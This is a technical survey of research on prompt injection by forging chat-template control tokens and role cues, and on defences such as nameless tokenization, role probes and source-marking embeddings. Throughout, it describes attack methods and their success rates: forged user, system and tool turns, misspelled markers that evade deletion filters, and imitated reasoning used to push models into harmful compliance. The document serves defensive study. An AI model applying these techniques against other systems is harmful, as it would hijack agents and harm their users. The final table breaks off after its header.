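For their audit, Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They excluded 120 without a chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running the developer's code. For each of the remaining 256, they found the control tokens that the template produces and checked whether text in a user's message could produce the same identifiers.

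It could in all 256 models. With the special-token setting on, it still could in 56.6% of them. The results varied widely by developer:

| Developer | Models | Still forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |

The setting fails because it splits only tokens that the model's developer has labelled as special. Developers often don't label the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning that way. The setting therefore often misses the markers that matter most to AI agents, because the output of tools such as web search and email is a common source of untrusted text.

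Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in a separate audit of 400 popular chat models. They grouped models whose tokenizers behave identically into 67 configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 models, the setting left 1 to 19 tool or reasoning markers intact.

A developer who turns the setting on gets no warning about the tokens it skips. Zhan and colleagues also describe a shortcut that fails without warning. Calling the tokenizer's merging step directly avoids the table of added tokens, but it also skips the steps that prepare the text, so it drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emojis. A test with plain English characters would miss these errors.

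Some trained defences depend on the library to keep messages apart. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) train models to ignore instructions in messages labelled as untrusted. They assume that a well-written library prevents text from escaping its own message. The audits suggest that developers should check that their library does this before relying on such a model.

### Control tokens without names

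Yang and colleagues' solution is to make sure that no text in a message can produce a reserved identifier. If $E$ is the function that encodes messages and $C$ is the set of reserved identifiers, the condition is:

$$E(t)\cap C=\varnothing\quad\text{for every text } t$$

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, so the formula means that the encoded text and the reserved identifiers have nothing in common.

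To meet this condition, they copy the tokenizer, empty the copy's table of added tokens, and remove the step that automatically adds markers at the start or end of a text. The copy has the same vocabulary and merge rules, but no entry that links a marker's string to its identifier. They call the control tokens nameless because they still have identifiers and vectors, but no string that produces them.

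The template still needs its markers, so the software first fills it with placeholders instead of the real messages. Every control-token string in the result must then come from the template, and the software replaces each one with its identifier. It then inserts the real messages and uses the copied tokenizer to encode each stretch of text between markers as a whole, including any template text next to a message, so ordinary messages get the same tokens as before. The method works with any template because it uses only the template's output.

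Nameless tokenization doesn't need to recognise forged markers, so it doesn't have to anticipate the ways to write them, as a filter does. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16,415 generated variations of control-token strings, with changes in case, spacing and Unicode form. The ordinary tokenizers produced a reserved identifier from 27.3% of them, compared with 5.1% when the special-token setting was on and none with nameless tokenization. Filters that searched for the strings also blocked every variation, but they changed the message to do so.

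The guarantee assumes that only the table of added tokens can produce a reserved identifier. Zhan and colleagues point out that the open model Kimi-K2 has five tool markers in its base vocabulary, so emptying the table doesn't rule them out. For such models, they propose an encoder that finds the shortest way to spell a text without the reserved entries. It always finds one because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

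Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes the same basic idea. Software encodes each message separately and inserts the control tokens as numbers, so users can't create one by typing text. But when Yang and colleagues ran Ministral-3-8B, one of Mistral's models, with its standard tokenizer, markers in messages still became reserved identifiers. The design protects a model only if every program that runs it encodes its input this way.

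### Appearance and identifier in five models

Nameless tokenization also lets researchers measure how much of a forged marker's effect comes from its identifier. Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 short tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or answering a question about a passage. They inserted into each task's text an instruction to output a particular string, and counted the attack as successful if the string appeared in the answer. They varied only what came before the instruction.

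| Before the injected instruction | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No marker | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% |
| Real markers as ordinary tokens | 92.8% |
| Real markers as reserved identifiers | 99.9% |

The markers in the last two rows used identical characters and made it look as if the assistant had replied and the user had then sent a new message. The markers' appearance added 30.4 percentage points to the success rate, while their identifiers added only 7.1. Misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones written in ordinary tokens, so the models seem to respond to text that looks like a boundary rather than to one particular string.

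But the gain varied widely between models. The identifier added 32.8 points in Ministral-3-8B and no more than 2.0 in each of the other four models. In those four, markers in ordinary tokens already succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the identifier could add at most two points, however strongly the model responded to it.

Zhan and colleagues found that a similar ceiling effect explained why Deng and colleagues had seen no effect from splitting the markers on Qwen3-8B. Deng and colleagues had measured the probability of one tool call, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When Zhan and colleagues counted completed attacks on the same model, the same kind of split lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points.

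The identifier's effect also depends on the wording of the injected instruction, so no single figure describes it for a given model. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a second instruction that used a different pretext. It succeeded 85.0% of the time without any marker. Markers in ordinary tokens raised this to 92.0%, so appearance added 7.0 points. With reserved identifiers, the rate was 90.8%, which is 1.2 points lower than with ordinary tokens. In Ministral, the identifier had added 32.8 points to the first instruction's success rate, but it lowered the second's by 1.4 points.

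### When the model has a reason to ignore the text

In those tests, the injected instruction was part of the user's message, and the system message described the task but contained no warning. Models normally follow instructions from users, so an attacker had little need for a convincing marker. The identifier mattered more when the model had a reason to ignore the injected text.

Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a short warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows how often the first injected instruction succeeded with this warning in place.

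| Model | No marker | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The warning stopped nearly all plain injections in Llama and Ministral, but forged markers with reserved identifiers got past it almost every time. Averaged over the five models, the identifier now added about 27 points and appearance about 10. The warning had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, so changing the tokenizer couldn't help that model either.

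Deleting the markers worked better than nameless tokenization in some of these tests. In Ministral, deletion cut the success rate of forged turns to 0.7%, compared with 23.3% for nameless tokenization, because it removed the markers' appearance as well as their identifiers. But an attacker could get around deletion by misspelling the markers, and forged turns with misspelled markers succeeded 22.6% of the time.

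Forged tool results depended even more on the identifier. Two of the five models, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral, have a template with a separate role for tools. With the original system message, forged tool results succeeded 33.1% of the time on average across these two, and nameless tokenization cut this to 7.4%. Almost all of the drop came from Qwen, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. The forged results had not worked on Ministral even before the identifiers were removed. With the warning added, nameless tokenization cut Qwen's rate from 53.4% to 0.7%. Models may be unlikely to treat text as a tool's output unless the reserved identifiers mark it as such.

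Zhan and colleagues found larger effects in agents. They edited one tool's output to include markers that appeared to start a new system message, followed by an instruction to use another, harmful tool. An attack succeeded if the model called the harmful tool.

Splitting a marker also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, and the added length alone could affect the model. A control version kept the reserved identifiers but split ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. The extra tokens changed the success rate by less than two points.

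| Model | Role labels in plain words | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% |

The last column comes from the version with matching length. For the three models other than Qwen, the identifier made a difference of 58 to 60 points. In a second type of attack, which tried to steal a user's data, the difference was 39 to 66 points.

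Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. The identifier added 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' basic test, 48.3 in their test with the warning, and 58.2 in Zhan and colleagues' test. The simplest explanation is that Llama readily follows instructions in a user's message but needs stronger evidence to follow them in a tool's output or against a warning.

Qwen3-8B relied more on appearance, apparently because its reasoning led it to treat the forged text as a new turn. With reasoning switched off, the success rate for markers written in ordinary tokens fell from 75% to 36%, while the rate for markers with reserved identifiers rose slightly. The gap between the two rates, which is the identifier's contribution, grew from 8 to 50 percentage points.

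The identifier also mattered in longer tasks, where an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out. In simulated banking tasks on Llama, forged markers succeeded 22.5% of the time with reserved identifiers and 6.7% without them. Llama completed about a quarter of the users' own tasks in both cases.

### Forged system turns after the fix

Removing the identifier can also make an attack more successful. Yang and colleagues tested markers that appeared to start a new system message instead of a user's message. These attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with the original system message and standard tokenization, and 68.0% with nameless tokenization.

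The rate rose from 8.8% to 51.7% in Gemma, from 25.7% to 90.9% in Llama and from 0% to 27.0% in Ministral. It fell from 100% to 71.3% in Qwen and barely changed in GPT-OSS.

When the forged markers are encoded with reserved identifiers, they move the instruction out of the user's message and into a system turn, where Gemma, Llama and Ministral mostly didn't act on it. When the markers are encoded as ordinary tokens, they can't end the user's message, so the instruction stays where requests normally appear. Deleting the markers had a similar effect and raised the average to 64.5%.

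This increase is of little help to an attacker who can choose between methods. On average, the most successful method was forging a user's turn before the change, at 99.9%, and using misspelled markers afterwards, at 93.0%. Nameless tokenization therefore leaves most of the risk in place for a service with no other defence.

### What stripping costs

A filter that deletes chat markers from messages also deletes them when a user has a good reason to include them. For example, a developer might ask a chatbot why a log file contains the wrong markers. If the filter deletes the markers first, the model's input no longer contains the problem.

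Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 questions about short blocks of text that contained a model's own markers. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with a given word. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Treatment of the message | Copy | First marker | Count | Replace | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
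| Standard tokenization | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Markers deleted | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Markers replaced by a placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Markers in look-alike characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Standard tokenization does badly because the markers are encoded as real control tokens. To copy a marker, the model has to output a control token, which can end its answer early. With nameless tokenization, the markers are ordinary text, so the model can read and copy them. Placeholders and look-alike characters did better only when the model had to replace the markers, a task that doesn't require their exact text.

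On the ordinary tasks without attacks, all the methods scored between 88.6% and 89.1%. None of them changed the tokens of those prompts, which contained no markers. The test shows what happens to text about markers, but not how common such text is. Such text may be rare in many agents' work. When Zhan and colleagues ran a similar encoder on 562 tool outputs from two standard benchmarks, it changed no tokens. Markers in messages would be much more common for a service that helps people build chatbots.

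### Can a nearby token replace a control token?

If the argument about neighbours is right, an ordinary token with a vector close to a control token's could take its place. Zhan and colleagues tested this by keeping the reserved markers in position, replacing their vectors, and counting how often the injected tool call succeeded.

| Vector used for the marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
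| Its own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another control token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |

In Llama, the nearest ordinary token's vector worked as well as the marker's own. In Qwen, it succeeded 78.2% of the time, the same rate as splitting the marker into ordinary tokens. Qwen has no ordinary token close to the marker that opens a turn. The highest cosine similarity among its 151,643 ordinary tokens is 0.070, so even the nearest token's vector is almost perpendicular to the marker's.

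The Llama result fits the argument but doesn't show that closeness is the cause, because the experiment didn't include the vector of a distant ordinary token. A related test by Zhan and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. A marker can be split into ordinary tokens in many ways, and they compared the split whose average vector was closest to the marker's with one of the farthest. Using the closer split raised the success rate by 12 to 17 points in two Qwen models but made no clear difference in Llama.

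Ordinary tokens can still serve as substitutes in practice. When Zhan and colleagues searched for alternatives that contain no reserved identifier, the best one for each model came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the best attack without the tokenizer defence. For three of the four models, the best alternative used ordinary tokens with vectors near those of the real markers. So a service that removes every reserved identifier can't assume it has removed the markers' effect.

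Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to give control tokens much of their influence. Zhan and colleagues tested three models before and after this training, measuring how much the reserved identifiers raised the score of the attacker's tool relative to the tool the user needed. Before the training, the identifiers had almost no effect in one model and shifted the scores toward the user's tool in the other two. Afterwards, they shifted the scores toward the attacker's tool in all three.

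## How models judge who is speaking

Forged markers often worked even when the tokenizer encoded them as ordinary text. If a model infers who wrote a passage from its style, a forged passage may work without markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by examining a model's internal states to find which speaker it assigned to each token.

### Five roles

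Ye and colleagues call the control tokens and names that mark a role its tags, and they describe five roles:

| Role | Contents | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | the developer's instructions | follow them, even over the user's |
| User | the person's messages | follow them within the system's limits |
| Reasoning | the model's working before it answers | rely on its conclusions |
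| Assistant | the model's replies | treat them as its own earlier words |
| Tool | web pages, files and other results | use them as information, not as orders |

The usual ranking of system over user over tool does not include the model's own reasoning, but in practice models give it a lot of authority. A model that re-examined every conclusion it had just reached would gain little from reasoning.

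A model may refuse a command in a web page because it detects that the text came from a tool, which would work for any wording, or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack, which fails when the attack is new. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues needed a way to measure which role the model internally assigns to the text.

### A probe that learns only from tags

They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one internal state $h$ and gives each role $r$ a probability:

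$$P(r\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h+b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s\cdot h+b_s}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role and leaves the model itself unchanged.

If this probe were trained on real conversations, it could score well by recognising questions rather than user tags, because user messages tend to be questions and requests. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text and placed each one inside the tags of all five roles. The words were identical in every copy, so only the tags could explain a difference between the internal states. The researchers left out the states at the tags themselves and added filler text where a passage's position in the template would have revealed its role.

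Each layer has its own trained probe, and the reported results come mainly from the middle layer. A token's reasoning score is the probability the probe assigns to the reasoning role, and scores for the other roles are defined the same way.

### Style against tags

In their first test, Ye and colleagues took a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes and ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored as its original role.

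| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All inside user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With correct tags, user and assistant text scored only 3% and 5% as reasoning, so the probe worked on real dialogue. Removing the tags barely changed the scores, and the reasoning text scored just 2% as user text when placed inside user tags. The probe had learned only how tags affect internal states, so reasoning-style writing must shift those states in a similar direction, strongly enough to outweigh a contradictory tag.

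One conversation is weak evidence, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put the text inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. The table shows the scores for the text users had written.

| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
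| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points. Assistant replies inside tool tags still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text.

For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell at later positions. A genuine system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%.

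### Role confusion and successful injections

Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for text that registers with a model as a different role from the one its tags give it. To test whether role confusion predicts prompt injection, they gave gpt-oss-20b access to a file of fake credentials and had it summarise web pages. Each page contained a hidden command to send the file elsewhere.

The researchers placed the same command in 212 versions of surrounding text. Some identified the speaker in plain words, some imitated other models' chat markers, and 30 contained no sign of a role. In 1,000 trials, the researchers measured the user score of the command's tokens before the model wrote anything. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring band and 70% in the highest.

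The researchers included the claimed role in a regression because versions that claim to come from the user might be better attacks, whatever the probe measures. With the role included, a 0.1 rise in the user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But at equal scores, claiming to be the user rather than the assistant multiplied the odds by about 2.3, so the score misses part of the surrounding text's effect.

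### The rewording test

Ye and colleagues also varied style while keeping the argument the same. They used an attack that adds an imitation of the model's own reasoning to a harmful request, as if the model had already decided to comply. When another model rewrote each imitation in ordinary prose, the attack's average success rate across six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones.

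They then changed one aspect of the style at a time and measured the effect on gpt-oss-20b:

| What the rewrite changed | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One common two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five common phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The paper elsewhere gives this model a success rate above 80%, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures.

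The test is good evidence that style affects whether the attack works, because the tags and the argument stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about why, because a rewrite can also change a passage's length or how confident it sounds, and those changes could affect the model without changing the role it infers.

An imitation can resemble the reasoning it copies without sharing any particular token with it or containing tokens with similar vectors. The similarity appears only after the model's layers have combined many tokens, so the neighbours here are internal states and whole passages, which no list of tokens can describe. A filter that removed the most telling phrase would still leave the attack with a 42% success rate, and it would damage ordinary sentences that use the same two words.

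A single token can still strongly affect the reasoning score. In gpt-oss-20b, "The" raised the score only when it had no leading space. The model's reasoning starts directly after a control token, so its first word has no leading space.

### Cause or symptom

A probe's score can predict behaviour without measuring its cause. Suppose a probe uses only the first coordinate of a state. Reasoning tags shift the state by (1, 0), and reasoning style shifts it by (1, 3), so both change the score by the same amount. If whether the model complies depends on the second coordinate, the score will still separate successful imitations from reworded ones, but changing the first coordinate won't affect compliance.

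Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, looked for this problem in a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. He reproduced the direction of the main results in gpt-oss-20b. He then left the text of 16 attacks unchanged and pushed the model's internal states along the probe's reasoning direction, a technique called steering. This changed the probe's score but barely changed the attacks' success rate. Steering along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so his steering was too weak to confirm or refute the theory.

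Next he replaced the states of an imitation with those of its reworded version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. He suspects that the score is a symptom of whatever causes success, because about 95% of the difference between the two versions' states lay outside the directions the probe measures, and the score did not predict success among passages in the same style. He still considers the question open.

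Charles Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions measure the role rather than control it, and said that the authors' early success with steering had not proved robust. He also accepted that the rewording test is hard to interpret because a rewrite changes many things at once.

Ye's causal argument is based on the web-page trials, where the command was fixed and only its surroundings varied. The score was measured before the attack succeeded or failed, so the outcome could not have influenced it. Any hidden factor that caused both would have to respond to real tags and to false claims about the speaker, and also affect compliance. He argues that such a factor would be the role itself or part of it.

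This works only if the surrounding text affects success solely through the role the model infers. The regression casts some doubt on this, because the claimed role still mattered when scores were equal. But an imprecise probe could also produce that result by missing part of the role's effect.

A later steering experiment in the web-page setting did change behaviour. During a run, it added to the model's internal states the difference between the command's states after a user label and after a tool label. Success rose from almost zero to nearly 80%, and steering the other way reduced it to almost zero. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but the added difference includes everything the two labels change, not only the role. The experiment also used only one model and didn't cover imitated reasoning.

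In other settings too, probes can predict a model's behavior accurately but be of little help in changing it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting system and user instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. Probes on the model's internal states predicted which instruction it would follow with up to 97% accuracy. In a test on four of these conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share of answers that followed the system instruction from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Steering along the average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53.0%.

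### When tags do change behaviour

Ye and colleagues measured roles in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but ran the web-page trials on only one. Their write-up, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), reports that gpt-oss-20b separates all five roles unusually well, while reasoning is less distinct in many other models, and that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these closed models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own reasoning, rather than to read the tags correctly.

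In other experiments, tags had large effects on behaviour, as reserved identifiers did in Zhan and colleagues' tests of forged markers. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false statement, such as a wrong multiplication, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the error. When the researchers repeated the statement in a message with another role, the model explicitly rejected it 3% of the time as a tool result, 60% as a user message and 87% as a system memory. The statement was repeated in all three roles, so repetition can't explain the differences between them. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and a model that didn't mention the error often still reached the right answer.

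A tag can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions, either split between a system and a user message or together in one user message. Using the system role made Gemma-4-31B 45 points more likely to follow the first instruction, but made Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely to do so.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found a similar reversal in 14 open models. They kept each instruction's text fixed and changed its position, its role or a written label naming its source. When instructions conflicted in tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the models followed an operator's policy at the start of the conversation less often if it was a system message than if it was a labelled user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.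 The models also followed the first of two conflicting lines more often when both were in one message (72% to 95% of the time) than when each had its own (23% to 63%).

Tags therefore affect what models do, even where style dominates a probe's score. How much they matter depends on the model and the task.

### Why training leaves several cues in use

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains this mixture by comparing three rules a model could learn for identifying a speaker.

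| Rule the model uses | Ordinary conversation | Misleading style | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and meaning | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Anything that looks like a marker | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Reserved identifiers only | correct | correct | correct | correct |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training gives a model little reason to prefer the safe one.

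They tested which cues current models use by asking the models whether a snippet came from a tool. Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Combining the two cues fooled nearly every model. In simple agent tasks, injected text that imitated a user's message in both ways succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

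Training a model against one cue can make it rely on the other. After ordinary instruction training, a two-layer model built by Edelman and colleagues relied on content to judge who was speaking. When they trained it to resist misleading content, it began to trust forged markers instead. Similarly, training Qwen3.5-27B to resist either misleading content or forgeries of its own markers didn't protect it from the other.

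### Probes as detectors

A service always knows the true role of each message, so it can compare that role with a probe's score and flag tool output that the probe scores as user text. Ye and colleagues had left open whether this would work. Edelman and colleagues made it work by training their probes on whole artificial conversations instead of single messages. The best training data was random tokens, which gave the probes no style to learn. These probes separated clean tool output from successful impersonations almost perfectly, and did better than probes trained on real examples of injections.

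In a different test, the role score was useful but not the best signal. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal measures on 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless texts for each of two models. They adapted the role probe to measure how much the injected text registered as a system message. On Qwen3.6-35B, a successful injection scored higher than a harmless text 82% of the time, and a failed one did so 63% of the time. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 80% and 76%. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task did better on successful injections, at 95% on Qwen and 89% on Gemma.

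The role score therefore seems to reflect only part of how an injection gains influence. A detector based on roles can also miss an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. If a web page persuades a model to act while the probe still classifies it as tool output, the probe and the tags agree, so the detector doesn't flag it.

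## Marking the source of text in the vectors

A service can distinguish text from its own system prompt, the user and web pages. A chat template marks where each message came from with a few control tokens at its edges, and the model has to keep track of the source in between. If models act on vectors, the service could instead change every token's vector according to its source. The word "delete" would then have one vector in a user's request and another in a web page, even if the page's text is attributed to the user.

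### Adding a vector for each source

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave models a second, tiny embedding table. It has one row for each of four sources: system messages, user messages, outside data and the model's own output. The model's input at position $m$ is the sum of two rows:

$$x_m = E[t_m] + S[r_m]$$

Here $E[t_m]$ is the token's ordinary embedding, and $S[r_m]$ is the row for its source. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the new table holds only 16,384 numbers, which the model learns during fine-tuning.

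Suppose "delete" has the vector (1.0, 0.2), the row for users is (0.1, 0.0) and the row for data is (0.0, 0.5). The model receives (1.1, 0.2) when the word appears in a user's message and (1.0, 0.7) when it appears in a web page. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so the word keeps most of its direction. The difference between the two vectors is the same for every token.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 52,000 instructions paired with responses. In a second version of the training data, half of the examples that included a separate text also contained an injected instruction that the model was meant to ignore, as in StruQ's training. They then tried 17 fixed injections, most of which imitated a finished response followed by a new request. The table shows the average attack success rate.

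| How the input marks sources | Ordinary training data | Training data with injections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text labels | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| Plain-text labels and source vectors | 75.5% | 5.4% |
| Reserved tokens | 75.2% | 0.3% |
| Reserved tokens and source vectors | 49.0% | 0.2% |

With ordinary training data, reserved tokens and source vectors helped only when combined. Training on injections helped far more, and with it, the vectors added little. They still helped when the injected text appeared at both ends of the data, a placement not used in training. Four attacks of this kind succeeded 17.1% of the time with reserved tokens alone and 9.7% of the time with source vectors added.

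### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave the vectors of instructions alone and rotate those of data by 90 degrees. The software takes the coordinates in pairs, swaps each pair and reverses one sign:

$$R(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\ldots)=(-x_2,\,x_1,\,-x_4,\,x_3,\ldots)$$

"Delete" stays at (1.0, 0.2) in an instruction and is rotated 90 degrees to (−0.2, 1.0) in data. Every token's two versions are perpendicular in this way. The rotation preserves lengths and distances, so two tokens that are close in instructions are equally close in data, and it adds no parameters to train. When Zverev and colleagues compared eight angles in Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees worked best.

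They fine-tuned six pretrained models on 51,800 examples that contained no attacks. For comparison, they also trained versions with source vectors and ordinary versions with neither change. The ordinary versions had reserved tokens around the instructions and data, and a prompt explaining which was which.

The main measure, the separation score, is calculated by adding an unrelated command to either the instruction or the data. If a model follows 100 commands in the instruction and 30 of those same commands in the data, its score is 70%. The table shows this score for four of the models, along with the average success rate of four fixed injections.

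| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, source vectors | Separation, ASIDE | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 8.1% |

ASIDE raised the separation score in all six models, by 12 to 44 points. The average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the rate hardly changed in two of the Llama models. The large drop in Qwen3 is uncertain, because the ordinary version's attack success rate had a standard deviation of 29 points across three runs. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, but it followed 25.3% of the legitimate commands in the instruction, down from 45.0%.

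To test whether the rotation itself mattered, Zverev and colleagues used unrotated vectors for the injected words in a trained ASIDE model. The text and the weights stayed the same, but the model followed the injected command almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than a role probe's score because the experiment changed the mark directly.

ASIDE's rotation may work better than an added vector because it persists into later layers of the model. Probes could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the input with either method. In later layers, probe accuracy for the model with added vectors fell to about the level of the ordinary model, while accuracy for ASIDE remained the highest.

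### Why text cannot forge the mark

The software gives the model a list of token identifiers and a list of their sources. Whoever writes a web page can influence only the identifiers. Even if the page contains perfect copies of control tokens or imitates the user's style, the software marks every token in it as data. Source marks cover ordinary words too, whereas nameless tokenization protects only the control tokens.

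An attacker could still look for tokens whose marked vectors resemble unmarked ones. To reproduce the instruction version of "delete" from inside a web page, they would need a token at (0.2, −1.0), because the rotation would turn it into (1.0, 0.2). A typical token is far from even its nearest neighbour, so close matches are probably rare, and the attacker would need one for every word of the instruction.

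The mark is also only as accurate as the service's labels. If a user pastes a web page into their own message, the page gets the user's mark. With Wu and colleagues' four sources, if the model repeats an injected instruction in its answer, that instruction gets the mark for the model's own output in the next turn.

### Why the model must learn to heed it

Before training, a source mark only changes some numbers in the vectors, and nothing makes the model treat marked text as less authoritative. As with reserved identifiers, training on ordinary conversations does little to teach the model this distinction.

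Wu and colleagues tested how much a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model relied on source vectors by giving data the user's vector. Only about 10,000 of the model's roughly 200,000 fine-tuning examples had separately marked parts. A simple injection succeeded 35.6% of the time without source vectors, 17.8% with correct ones and 23.6% when data had the user's vector. About two thirds of the improvement remained even when the vectors no longer distinguished the data from the user's message. Training with source vectors seems to have changed the model in other ways too.

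Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, don't rely on the model to learn this from the vectors alone. They add a source vector at the input but also change how attention scores each pair of positions:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The score $a_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The ordinary score compares two vectors of length $d$, $q_i$ and $k_j$, which the model computes from those positions. The added number $B$ depends only on the sources of the two positions, and is strongly negative when $i$ is in a user's or the assistant's text and $j$ is in untrusted text. For example, lowering $a_{ij}$ by 5 cuts position $j$'s weight relative to the others to less than 1% of what it was.

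In Llama-3-8B, fixed injections succeeded less than 1% of the time on all four test sets. When Zhang and colleagues set $B$ to zero but kept the source vectors, the success rate rose to between 68% and 90%, far above the original model's 17% to 33%. The trained model had relied on the change to attention and very little on the vectors. Vectors might still work alone, because the attention change had already sharply limited the model's access to untrusted text, so it could resist injections without learning what the vectors marked.

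Their low attack rates also depend on unusually precise labels. In the training data and the matching test set, only the injected words were labeled untrusted, while the text around them counted as trusted. A real service doesn't know which words in a web page are malicious, so it would have to label the whole page untrusted, and the model could then hardly use it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content along with attacks, and suggest finer categories of trust.

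Source vectors that leave attention unchanged don't guarantee separation either. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that these marks can't keep trusted and untrusted text separate while both pass through the same computation.

### An outside comparison

Yang and colleagues tested three models that Zverev's group had released. The models had the same base model and fine-tuning, and differed only in how they separated instructions from data. The tasks and injected instruction were the same as in the tests of nameless tokenization. The table shows the results with standard tokenization.

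| | Ordinary | Source vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
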